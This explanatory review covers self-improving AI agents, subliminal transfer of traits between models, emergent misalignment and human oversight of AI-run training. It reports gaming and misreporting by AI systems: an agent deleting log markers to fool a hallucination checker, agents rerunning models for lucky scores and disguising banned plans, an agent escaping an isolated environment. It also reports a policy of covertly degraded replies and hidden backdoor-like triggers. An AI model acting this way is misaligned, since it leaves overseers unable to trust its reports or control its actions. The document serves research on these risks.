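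3. The system tests the new agent on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. It needs no minimum score.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to view only the relevant lines of a file, replace a short passage instead of rewriting the whole file, and write several repairs and choose among them.

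In one comparison, the original agent made all the modifications, and the best score on SWE-bench still rose from 20% to 39%. The full system reached 50%, so 19 of the 30 percentage points gained did not depend on the agents improving themselves. Without the archive, when each new agent replaced the last, the score reached only 23%. However, *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) reports a rise from 17% to 53% on part of the same benchmark with a system that lacks this kind of branching search, so an archive may matter less than the drop to 23% suggests.

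Sakana AI, a Japanese company that took part in the research, also reported a case of cheating. The agents sometimes claimed to have run tests they had never run, and the researchers asked the system to reduce these hallucinations. To detect them, a checker looked for markers that genuine tool use leaves in the log. Although it could not access the checker, one agent got a high score by removing the markers, against its instructions.

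### Editing the improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't edit the human-written procedure that turns its test results into instructions for what to change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes this limit. A hyperagent combines the agent that does the task and the agent that proposes changes in one program, and it can rewrite any part of that program.

This matters most outside programming. Getting better at programming usually makes a system better at rewriting its own code, but getting better at writing poetry doesn't. Hyperagents learned to predict whether conferences had accepted particular AI papers, and their accuracy rose from zero to 71%, compared with 63% for a system people had built for the task. The zero is misleading, because the first agent failed to give its answers in the required format. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 59% after people rewrote its instructions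 for this task. The difference between its score and the hyperagents' was not statistically significant, but the hyperagents reached theirs without that help.

AIDE², a system from the company Weco, has two levels of agent. According to the technology site Noqta, an inner agent runs machine-learning experiments, and an outer agent rewrites the inner one's prompts, safeguards and search method. The outer agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and the inner one on the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. In 100 steps over eight days, the system found seven successively better versions of the inner agent. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) reports that the system keeps only changes that hold up on separate benchmarks, and a profile by AI Engineer says the budget for each evaluation is fixed.

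| System | What it can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools, prompts and working methods | The model's weights, the procedure for writing instructions, the archive's rules, the tests |
| Hyperagents | All of the agent's code, including how it proposes changes | The model's weights, the tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents |
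| AIDE² | The inner agent's prompts, safeguards and search method | The models' weights, the evaluation budget |

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes many earlier systems in which the rules for proposing, selecting and evaluating changes similarly stay largely fixed.

All three systems change the scaffold but not the model's weights, so their gains must come from using the same model better. Rewriting a scaffold can remove obstacles, such as a clumsy way of editing files, but each obstacle can be removed only once. Other systems change the weights. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes A-Evolve-Training, which tried different training techniques on a language model with 30 billion parameters and used the results to plan its next experiments. The model's benchmark score improved modestly over four rounds.

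### Choosing goals and noticing surprises

People chose what each of these systems should get better at. Zitong Yang, whose thesis on self-improving AI covers some of the experiments described earlier, sees this as one of two main gaps. He told Schlak (*Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, 2026) that a truly self-improving system would need only a broad instruction, such as to develop a superintelligence, and would work out the smaller tasks itself. He says today's models can't do this, and people still decide which part of the code to improve.

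Hyperagents suggests letting the tasks change along with the agents. But people would still indirectly set the standard for which tasks are worth learning, as in OMNI-EPIC.

A related missing piece is a way to recognise a useful ability that nobody has written a test for. Suppose that one agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive became unusually good at explaining bugs to beginners. The archive would keep the agent as long as it could still edit code, but the new ability would not improve its chances of becoming a parent and might go unnoticed for years, or forever.

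The hyperagents' notes contain a small sign of progress on this. In one run, version 55 predicted 63% of the conference decisions correctly, and version 64 predicted 61%. But the agent wrote that version 55 was "too harsh", because it recognised only 38% of the accepted papers. The agent considered version 64 better balanced and proposed combining the two. It had noticed a fault that the score didn't measure, although the researchers' fixed score still determined which versions were favoured.

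### Judging research

A designer that invents new methods also needs to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested this with two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each paper, an AI agent received the main question, and the researchers who wrote the paper reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, computing credits for experiments and full access to the web.

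The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both results, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions close to those of the human researchers, so a lack of ideas was not the main problem. They tested the ideas on small datasets that they picked by hand or made up, then presented weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

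The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human authors later raised. The agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance in dozens of revision rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and neither fundamentally changed its approach.

This complicates Yang's view that verification is the most important gap. He argues that a system may stall after the first loop if it can't tell whether its work is any good. In these experiments, the system received largely correct criticism but still failed to act on it, which suggests that choosing a better study is harder than recognizing a weak one.

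Two papers are a very small sample. The judges also knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. But the verdicts weren't close, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed nearly all the same faults when Kirgis and colleagues gave it one of the questions with a different scaffold. Both models predate GPT-6 Astra, which might do better.

AI-written papers have occasionally passed ordinary peer review. In 2025, one of three manuscripts from Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop. However, when NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review were repeated. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the successes.

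### Paying for real trials

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper says such agents could in principle rewrite their own training code and train a new model, but it leaves this untested because of the computing power required. Even for changes to the scaffold, the developers screened each new agent on ten tasks because the full benchmarks were too expensive. Designers of new training methods can test them on small models, but the results don't always carry over to large ones.

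Faster agents alone won't remove this obstacle. Suppose a research team spends half its time writing code and half waiting for experiments. If AI made the coding instantaneous, the team would work only twice as fast. To go faster still, it would need more computers or a way to learn as much from fewer experiments. The second option depends on good research judgement, which the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study lacked.

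### Whether the improver improves

A system can improve round after round while its method of making improvements gets no better. To show that the method has improved, researchers have to give earlier and later versions of the method the same starting system and budget, then compare what they produce. Chen, Zhu and Zheng call this a swap test in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026).

One review examined 90 studies whose authors described their systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claimed to have produced a better improver, 23 reported some related comparison, but only four compared earlier and later improvers from the same starting point with equal budgets. Only 22% of all 90 studies repeated the full loop and independently tested the results at least twice. Many of the other claims may be true, but the published evidence isn't enough to distinguish a better improver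 from a lucky run or a better starting point.

Scores inside the loop can be especially misleading. Chen and colleagues cite a robotics study in which new skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never succeeded at the task the skills were meant for. In another study, a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their accuracy stayed the same.

The hyperagents provide some of the better evidence that skill at improving agents can carry over to new tasks. The researchers took improvers that had developed on paper review and robot rewards and tested them on a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The improvers started with the original task agent and had 50 rounds to improve it, but could not change themselves during the test. In the median run, the grading agent's accuracy rose by 62 percentage points. The original improver, under the same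 conditions, produced no gain. The later improvers had acquired a memory of lessons from past attempts and a tool for tracking which changes had worked, both of which are useful for almost any task.

But the original task agent scored zero because of its output format, so part of this large gain came from fixing the format. The evolved improver also gave the full system a head start, but there is no clear evidence that it raised the system's final score. When the researchers ran the full system for 200 rounds, it reached 64.0% from the evolved starting point and 61.0% from the original one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

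The evidence for AIDE² is also unsettled. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that its outer improver has no decisive advantage over a strong baseline. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, is designed to select for better improvers more directly. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes how it guides the search with a measure that covers an agent's whole line of descendants. An agent with a mediocre score of its own can therefore still be a promising parent.

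### When gains compound

Suppose that the first round of self-improvement raises performance by a gain *g*, and that each later round yields *r* times the gain of the round before. After *n* rounds, the total gain is

*g*(1 + *r* + *r*² + ... + *r*^(*n*−1)) = *g*(1 − *r*^*n*)/(1 − *r*)

where the second form applies if *r* is not 1. If *r* is less than 1, the total never exceeds *g*/(1 − *r*). For a first gain of 10% of the starting performance, the totals are:

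| *r* | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 65% | 88% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 200% | None |
| 1.1 | 61% | 159% | 573% | None |

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert's phrase "lossy self-improvement" suits a loop in which each round gains less than the one before. After five rounds, such a loop can look much like one that will grow without limit. If the first round gains 10% and each later round gains *r* times as much as the previous one, the five gains total 41% for *r* = 0.9 and 61% for *r* = 1.1. A few successful rounds are therefore weak evidence of compounding, and *r* may also change as the easy improvements run out.

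*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines "recursive gain" as progress in which each system helps produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Fast progress does not prove that this kind of compounding is happening. If a company puts ten times as many agents on a problem, progress may speed up even though each improvement takes more work than the last.

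Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate the strength of the feedback for AI as a whole. They ask whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress without more human researchers or training compute. In their basic model, this requires

*a* + *bc* > 1

When algorithms become 1% more efficient, the pace of algorithmic progress changes by *a*%, apart from any help from AI. The same gain also makes AI *c*% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability raises the pace of progress by *b*%. Efficiency grows by the same percentage every year if *a* + *bc* is exactly 1, and by a rising percentage if it is above 1.

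For example, if *a* is 0.5, *b* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.5, the total is 0.8. Algorithms would keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. If *b* doubled to 1.2, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate. *a* alone has been well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, because new ideas get harder to find.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They calculate that each one-point rise would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. They estimate that the actual gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. Over a ten-point rise, research would become 2.4 times as productive at 9% per point, compared with four times at 15%.

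They call this a rough calculation, and engineers may misjudge how much AI helps them. The return seems to be rising, so the threshold could be within reach. But shortages of computing power, data or human judgement could weaken the feedback later. AI could also become much better at optimising AI benchmarks without improving as much at other valuable work.

Willison (2026) quotes a more optimistic argument about Anthropic's "compute multipliers", which are improvements that reduce the computing power needed to train the same model. A fourfold multiplier reduces it from 100 units to 25. According to the argument, multipliers build on each other, and Claude will eventually find them by itself at an increasing rate. It is plausible that they build on each other, since two independent fourfold multipliers would reduce the computing power needed 16-fold. But compounding also requires each improvement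 to make the next one easier to find, and multiplying existing savings doesn't show that.

### How close it is

In September 2026, researchers in China proposed five levels of self-improvement in the paper *The Last AI Built by Humans*. At the lowest level, AI carries out improvements that people have planned. At higher levels, it identifies its own weaknesses and decides how to address them, and at the fifth it improves the improvement process itself. The researchers acknowledge that the computing power needed to build and test each successor could cost more than the improvement is worth.

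*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes that these levels rank autonomy, not how strong the evidence of improvement is. A system could run without people and still make itself worse. Kayla Blomquist of the University of Oxford told Live Science that the paper describes a gradual handover, so there may never be an obvious "last" model built by people.

Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that the idea of AI "magically" producing better and better AI is "nonsense". Programs have improved themselves through evolution and reinforcement learning for decades, he says, without setting off such a process. A truly recursive system would also have to improve its training and its hardware, and test itself thoroughly in the real world.

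His historical point is a fair warning, but most of those programs used a fixed method of improvement, while newer systems have begun to edit theirs. His demand for better hardware seems too strict, since better algorithms can produce large gains on existing machines. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that between 2019 and 2026, algorithmic progress made training a model to GPT-2's level about 700 times faster. But companies were also expanding their computing power during those years, so nobody knows how long such gains would continue without that expansion.

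Weston and Foerster, in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), describe AI that rewrites its own code as "still in its infancy". They would rather have AI and people improve together, partly because they consider fully autonomous self-improvement dangerous. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that delegating more and more of its work to AI could, with enough compute, lead to a system that develops its own successor. The company adds that this has not happened and is not inevitable, but could happen before most institutions are ready.

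Clune compares self-improving AI to image generation a decade ago, when the pictures were poor but about to improve dramatically. He thinks solutions to all the obstacles already exist and need only refinement. In July 2026, he put the chance of self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five. He co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which has raised more than $650 million to build self-improving AI.

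## Inherited faults and human checks on AI-run training

A model that trains its successor can pass on its faults along with its abilities. Developers can remove faults that are visible in the training data, but the model can also pass on faults through data that looks harmless.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported an effect they called *subliminal learning*. They told a teacher model based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to love owls, then had it write only sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything related to animals and trained a student model on the rest. According to an Italian news report, MeteoWeb's *L'intelligenza artificiale e il contagio invisibile* (2026), the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Teachers with harmful tendencies also passed them on, even after the researchers removed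 numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

Cloud and colleagues also proved that a student should drift towards its teacher if both start from the same weights. Suppose that training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any given input, this changes the teacher's output by about *J*Δ, where *J* records how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one training step to match the teacher's output, that step is proportional to *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. Its overlap with the teacher's own change is

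Δ · (*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = |*J*Δ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input. Suppose a network has two weights and its output on some input is 3*w*₁ + *w*₂. If the teacher's weights rise by 0.1 and 0.2, its output rises by 0.5. To match this, the student raises its weights in the ratio 3 to 1. The teacher's ratio was 1 to 2, but both of the student's weights still move in the right direction.

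*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that this proof holds only near the shared starting point, while real training takes many steps. The effect still appears in practice. In the experiment that *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses, the teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits but also has extra outputs that play no part in the task. The student is trained only to copy those extra outputs on random noise, yet it picks up some of the teacher's skill without seeing a digit.

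*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a more concrete explanation for language models. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal state in a fairly consistent direction, which slightly changes the numbers it picks. The student can imitate those numbers by learning the same shift, which also represents cats in the student when both models use the same network. When the researchers removed the shift while the teacher was writing, the student picked up almost none of the preference.

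Skills can also pass from teacher to student in this way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small network with random weights, a task that no pretraining data could have contained. The teacher then extended lists of words and answered ordinary instructions, and the researchers filtered digits and task-related words out of the resulting text. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for this text explained 38% of the variation in the random network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best linear formula. A student trained only on the text explained none of the variation.

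In the same study, a student trained on number sequences from a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9%. Another teacher had learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, and its student did so 23.5% of the time. The students were copying abilities and habits their teachers already had, but nobody reading the training data could have told what they were learning.

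### How alike the two models must be

Cloud and colleagues found that number sequences largely failed to transmit traits between different base models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this condition with Pythia models of 160 million parameters. They counted the students whose preference for the teacher's animal was higher than that of every comparison student trained on unbiased data:

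| What teacher and student shared | Students above every comparison student | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the pretraining data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Shared starting weights are therefore not necessary, although *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argued that they were. Without them the effect is usually small, but in one run where the models shared neither property, the preference rose by 61 points. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap between model families. After training on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model that preferred cats, a Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers, while a Llama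 student did so in only a few per cent.

Subliminal learning is strongest when the designer and target are the same model or copies of it, as they were in the self-training work on SEAL, Absolute Zero and SOAR. Using a designer from another model family would reduce the risk but not remove it.

Researchers do not yet know how common the effect is in ordinary training. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed it in Qwen, where one student mentioned Donald Trump 78% of the time, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on neutral data. But they found almost no effect in the French model Ministral 8B. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, because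 it vanished when they trained every weight. That conclusion seems too broad, since Tang and colleagues found transfer in Pythia when they trained every weight.

### Bad behaviour that nobody trained for

A target can also acquire faults that were in neither its designer nor its training data. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models learned to write insecure code but also began to give toxic answers to general questions. This effect, called *emergent misalignment*, fits the definition of an emergent capability, except that it is unwanted. It was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for programming.

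In comparison runs, secure code did not have this effect, and neither did insecure code that the researchers presented as educational, so the flaws alone can't be responsible. An assistant that hands over unsafe code without a warning is careless or malicious, and the model may have learned to be that kind of assistant in general. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead emphasizes that narrow training erodes a model's earlier safety training, though both explanations could be true.

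The educational version also suggests a remedy, which is to give flawed examples a legitimate purpose in the training data. A designer model could do this easily, but only for flaws it had detected. If its goal were to raise a programming score, it might collect thousands of working but insecure answers without checking their security.

### What the checks can miss

Developers can keep records of which model wrote each piece of training data and what that model was trained on. They need these records because a model's faults may not be detectable in the data it writes. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a biased teacher model's number sequences from ordinary ones. Given one of each, it would have identified the biased teacher's sequence about 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

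Testing the teacher isn't enough either. When Tang and colleagues moved statements of preference from the end of a teacher's training documents to the beginning, the teacher stayed about as biased but passed on much less of the bias. Good records show which successors to suspect once someone finds a fault in a model, but they can't reveal the fault itself. Inspecting the model's weights might reveal it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) identified the hidden trait of nearly every student from its weights alone, though they were looking for simple traits such as a preference for an animal.

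Held-out tests, which the designer never sees, guard against cheating like that in PostTrainBench, where agents trained on test questions. These tests can still miss behaviour that depends on context. One of Nief and colleagues' student models mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the prompt began with the standard introduction used in training, but in 12.9% without it, not far above the original model's 8.9%.

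A rare trigger is even harder to catch. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger and the model reacts to it 23.5% of the time, as often as the student that answered in French did. A test with 1,000 random prompts would have only a 21% chance of showing the behaviour even once.

Held-out tests also become less reliable with repeated use. If each faulty successor has a 5% chance of passing by luck and a designer submits 50 of them, there is a 92% chance that at least one will pass. Even a thorough set of tests can miss a fault if it doesn't cover the relevant behaviour. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the behaviour involved.

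Developers also need to look for capabilities that nobody asked for. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. These policies call for evaluations that bring out a model's full capabilities, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment. This is the right aim, but it is hard to test for abilities that nobody has thought of.

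Another safeguard is to have people approve each successor. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) describes how OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and a board committee. Such a group can judge only what it has time to examine. Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, warns in Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* that engineers can become "rubber stamps" when they can't check AI agents' work in time. He suggests measuring oversight by how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognise how serious it could be.

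Developers can also raise compute in stages and test the model after each one. An early version of OpenAI's safety rules, summarised in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, required tests at least every time effective training compute doubled. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* supports small steps, citing evidence that in-context learning emerged fully within a fivefold increase in compute. A developer that tests at every doubling will test at least twice during such an increase, while one that tests at every tenfold increase may not test until it is over. Tests scheduled by compute can still miss changes that need hardly any training, such as direct edits to a model's weights.

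### AI systems that repair other models

These checks take human time, which becomes scarcer as AI speeds up the rest of development. This scarcity is the main argument for using AI in safety work too. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether language models can help safety research keep pace, given that they already help build their successors.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports the fullest test so far. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten faults, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and compliance with harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each agent repeatedly proposed a method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and received a score. The rules banned training data written by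 Claude or any larger model, so most methods used outputs from the model being trained. The ban also blocked the most obvious route for subliminal learning.

On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline)/(1 − baseline)

The researchers combined the benchmark scores for each fault with a geometric mean, which rates uneven progress lower than an ordinary average does. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 40% instead of 57%.

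According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the top methods made every target worse at following instructions, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points. They still passed the check for lost abilities because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

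The agents also outscored 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to devise methods and together covered seven of the ten faults. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods and kept the best, so luck probably inflated the agents' score. The size of the gap also depends on which human figure is used. On deception, Anthropic contrasts Claude's 85% with a human average of 20%, but says Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues see the result as support for having agents find promising methods that people then refine, not as a direct comparison.

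In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours, and the best set, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model's alignment score to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. The result is promising for using weaker models to train stronger ones. However, Sonnet had been optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score, so part of the gain may be over-optimisation, as happens with reward models. The researchers did not test whether such gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

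Some agents cheated, and a monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of these cases, the agent had rerun the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Others copied a benchmark's format into their training data or disguised a banned plan. None of these methods was the one reported for any fault. But Claude Opus 4.8, which ran the agents, also confirmed the cheating, so the count includes only what it could recognise in copies of itself. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, though future models may not.

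### Company policies

Most company rules apply when a model reaches users, but a designer model may train several successors before any of them reaches users. OpenAI says the risk assessments in its frontier governance framework apply to models it has deployed externally, and "in some cases" to internal ones that might get around oversight. Cybernews reports that after an agent reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated, OpenAI paused frontier reinforcement learning in September 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards.

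A *safety case* could set a clearer condition for resuming such a run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For a training run, developers would have to argue that the safeguards can contain both the present model and whatever it becomes during training. The second claim is much harder to support if new abilities can appear without warning.

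In June 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude would be less effective at helping with frontier model development, such as building pretraining systems. The company said users would not be able to see these limits, which it expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic (quoted in Willison, 2026). Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. Hidden limits would also make AI-run training harder to check, since a developer could not tell whether a run had failed because of a bad idea or because the AI designing it had been secretly limited.

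Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, criticised the policy on different grounds. He argued that a company that has the best model and wants to slow recursive self-improvement should stop using that model for its own frontier research and let everyone else use it. He said Anthropic was doing the reverse, which would advance the frontier and concentrate power. Howard himself would rather open up self-improvement than slow it down. Anthropic withdrew the policy after widespread protests from researchers.
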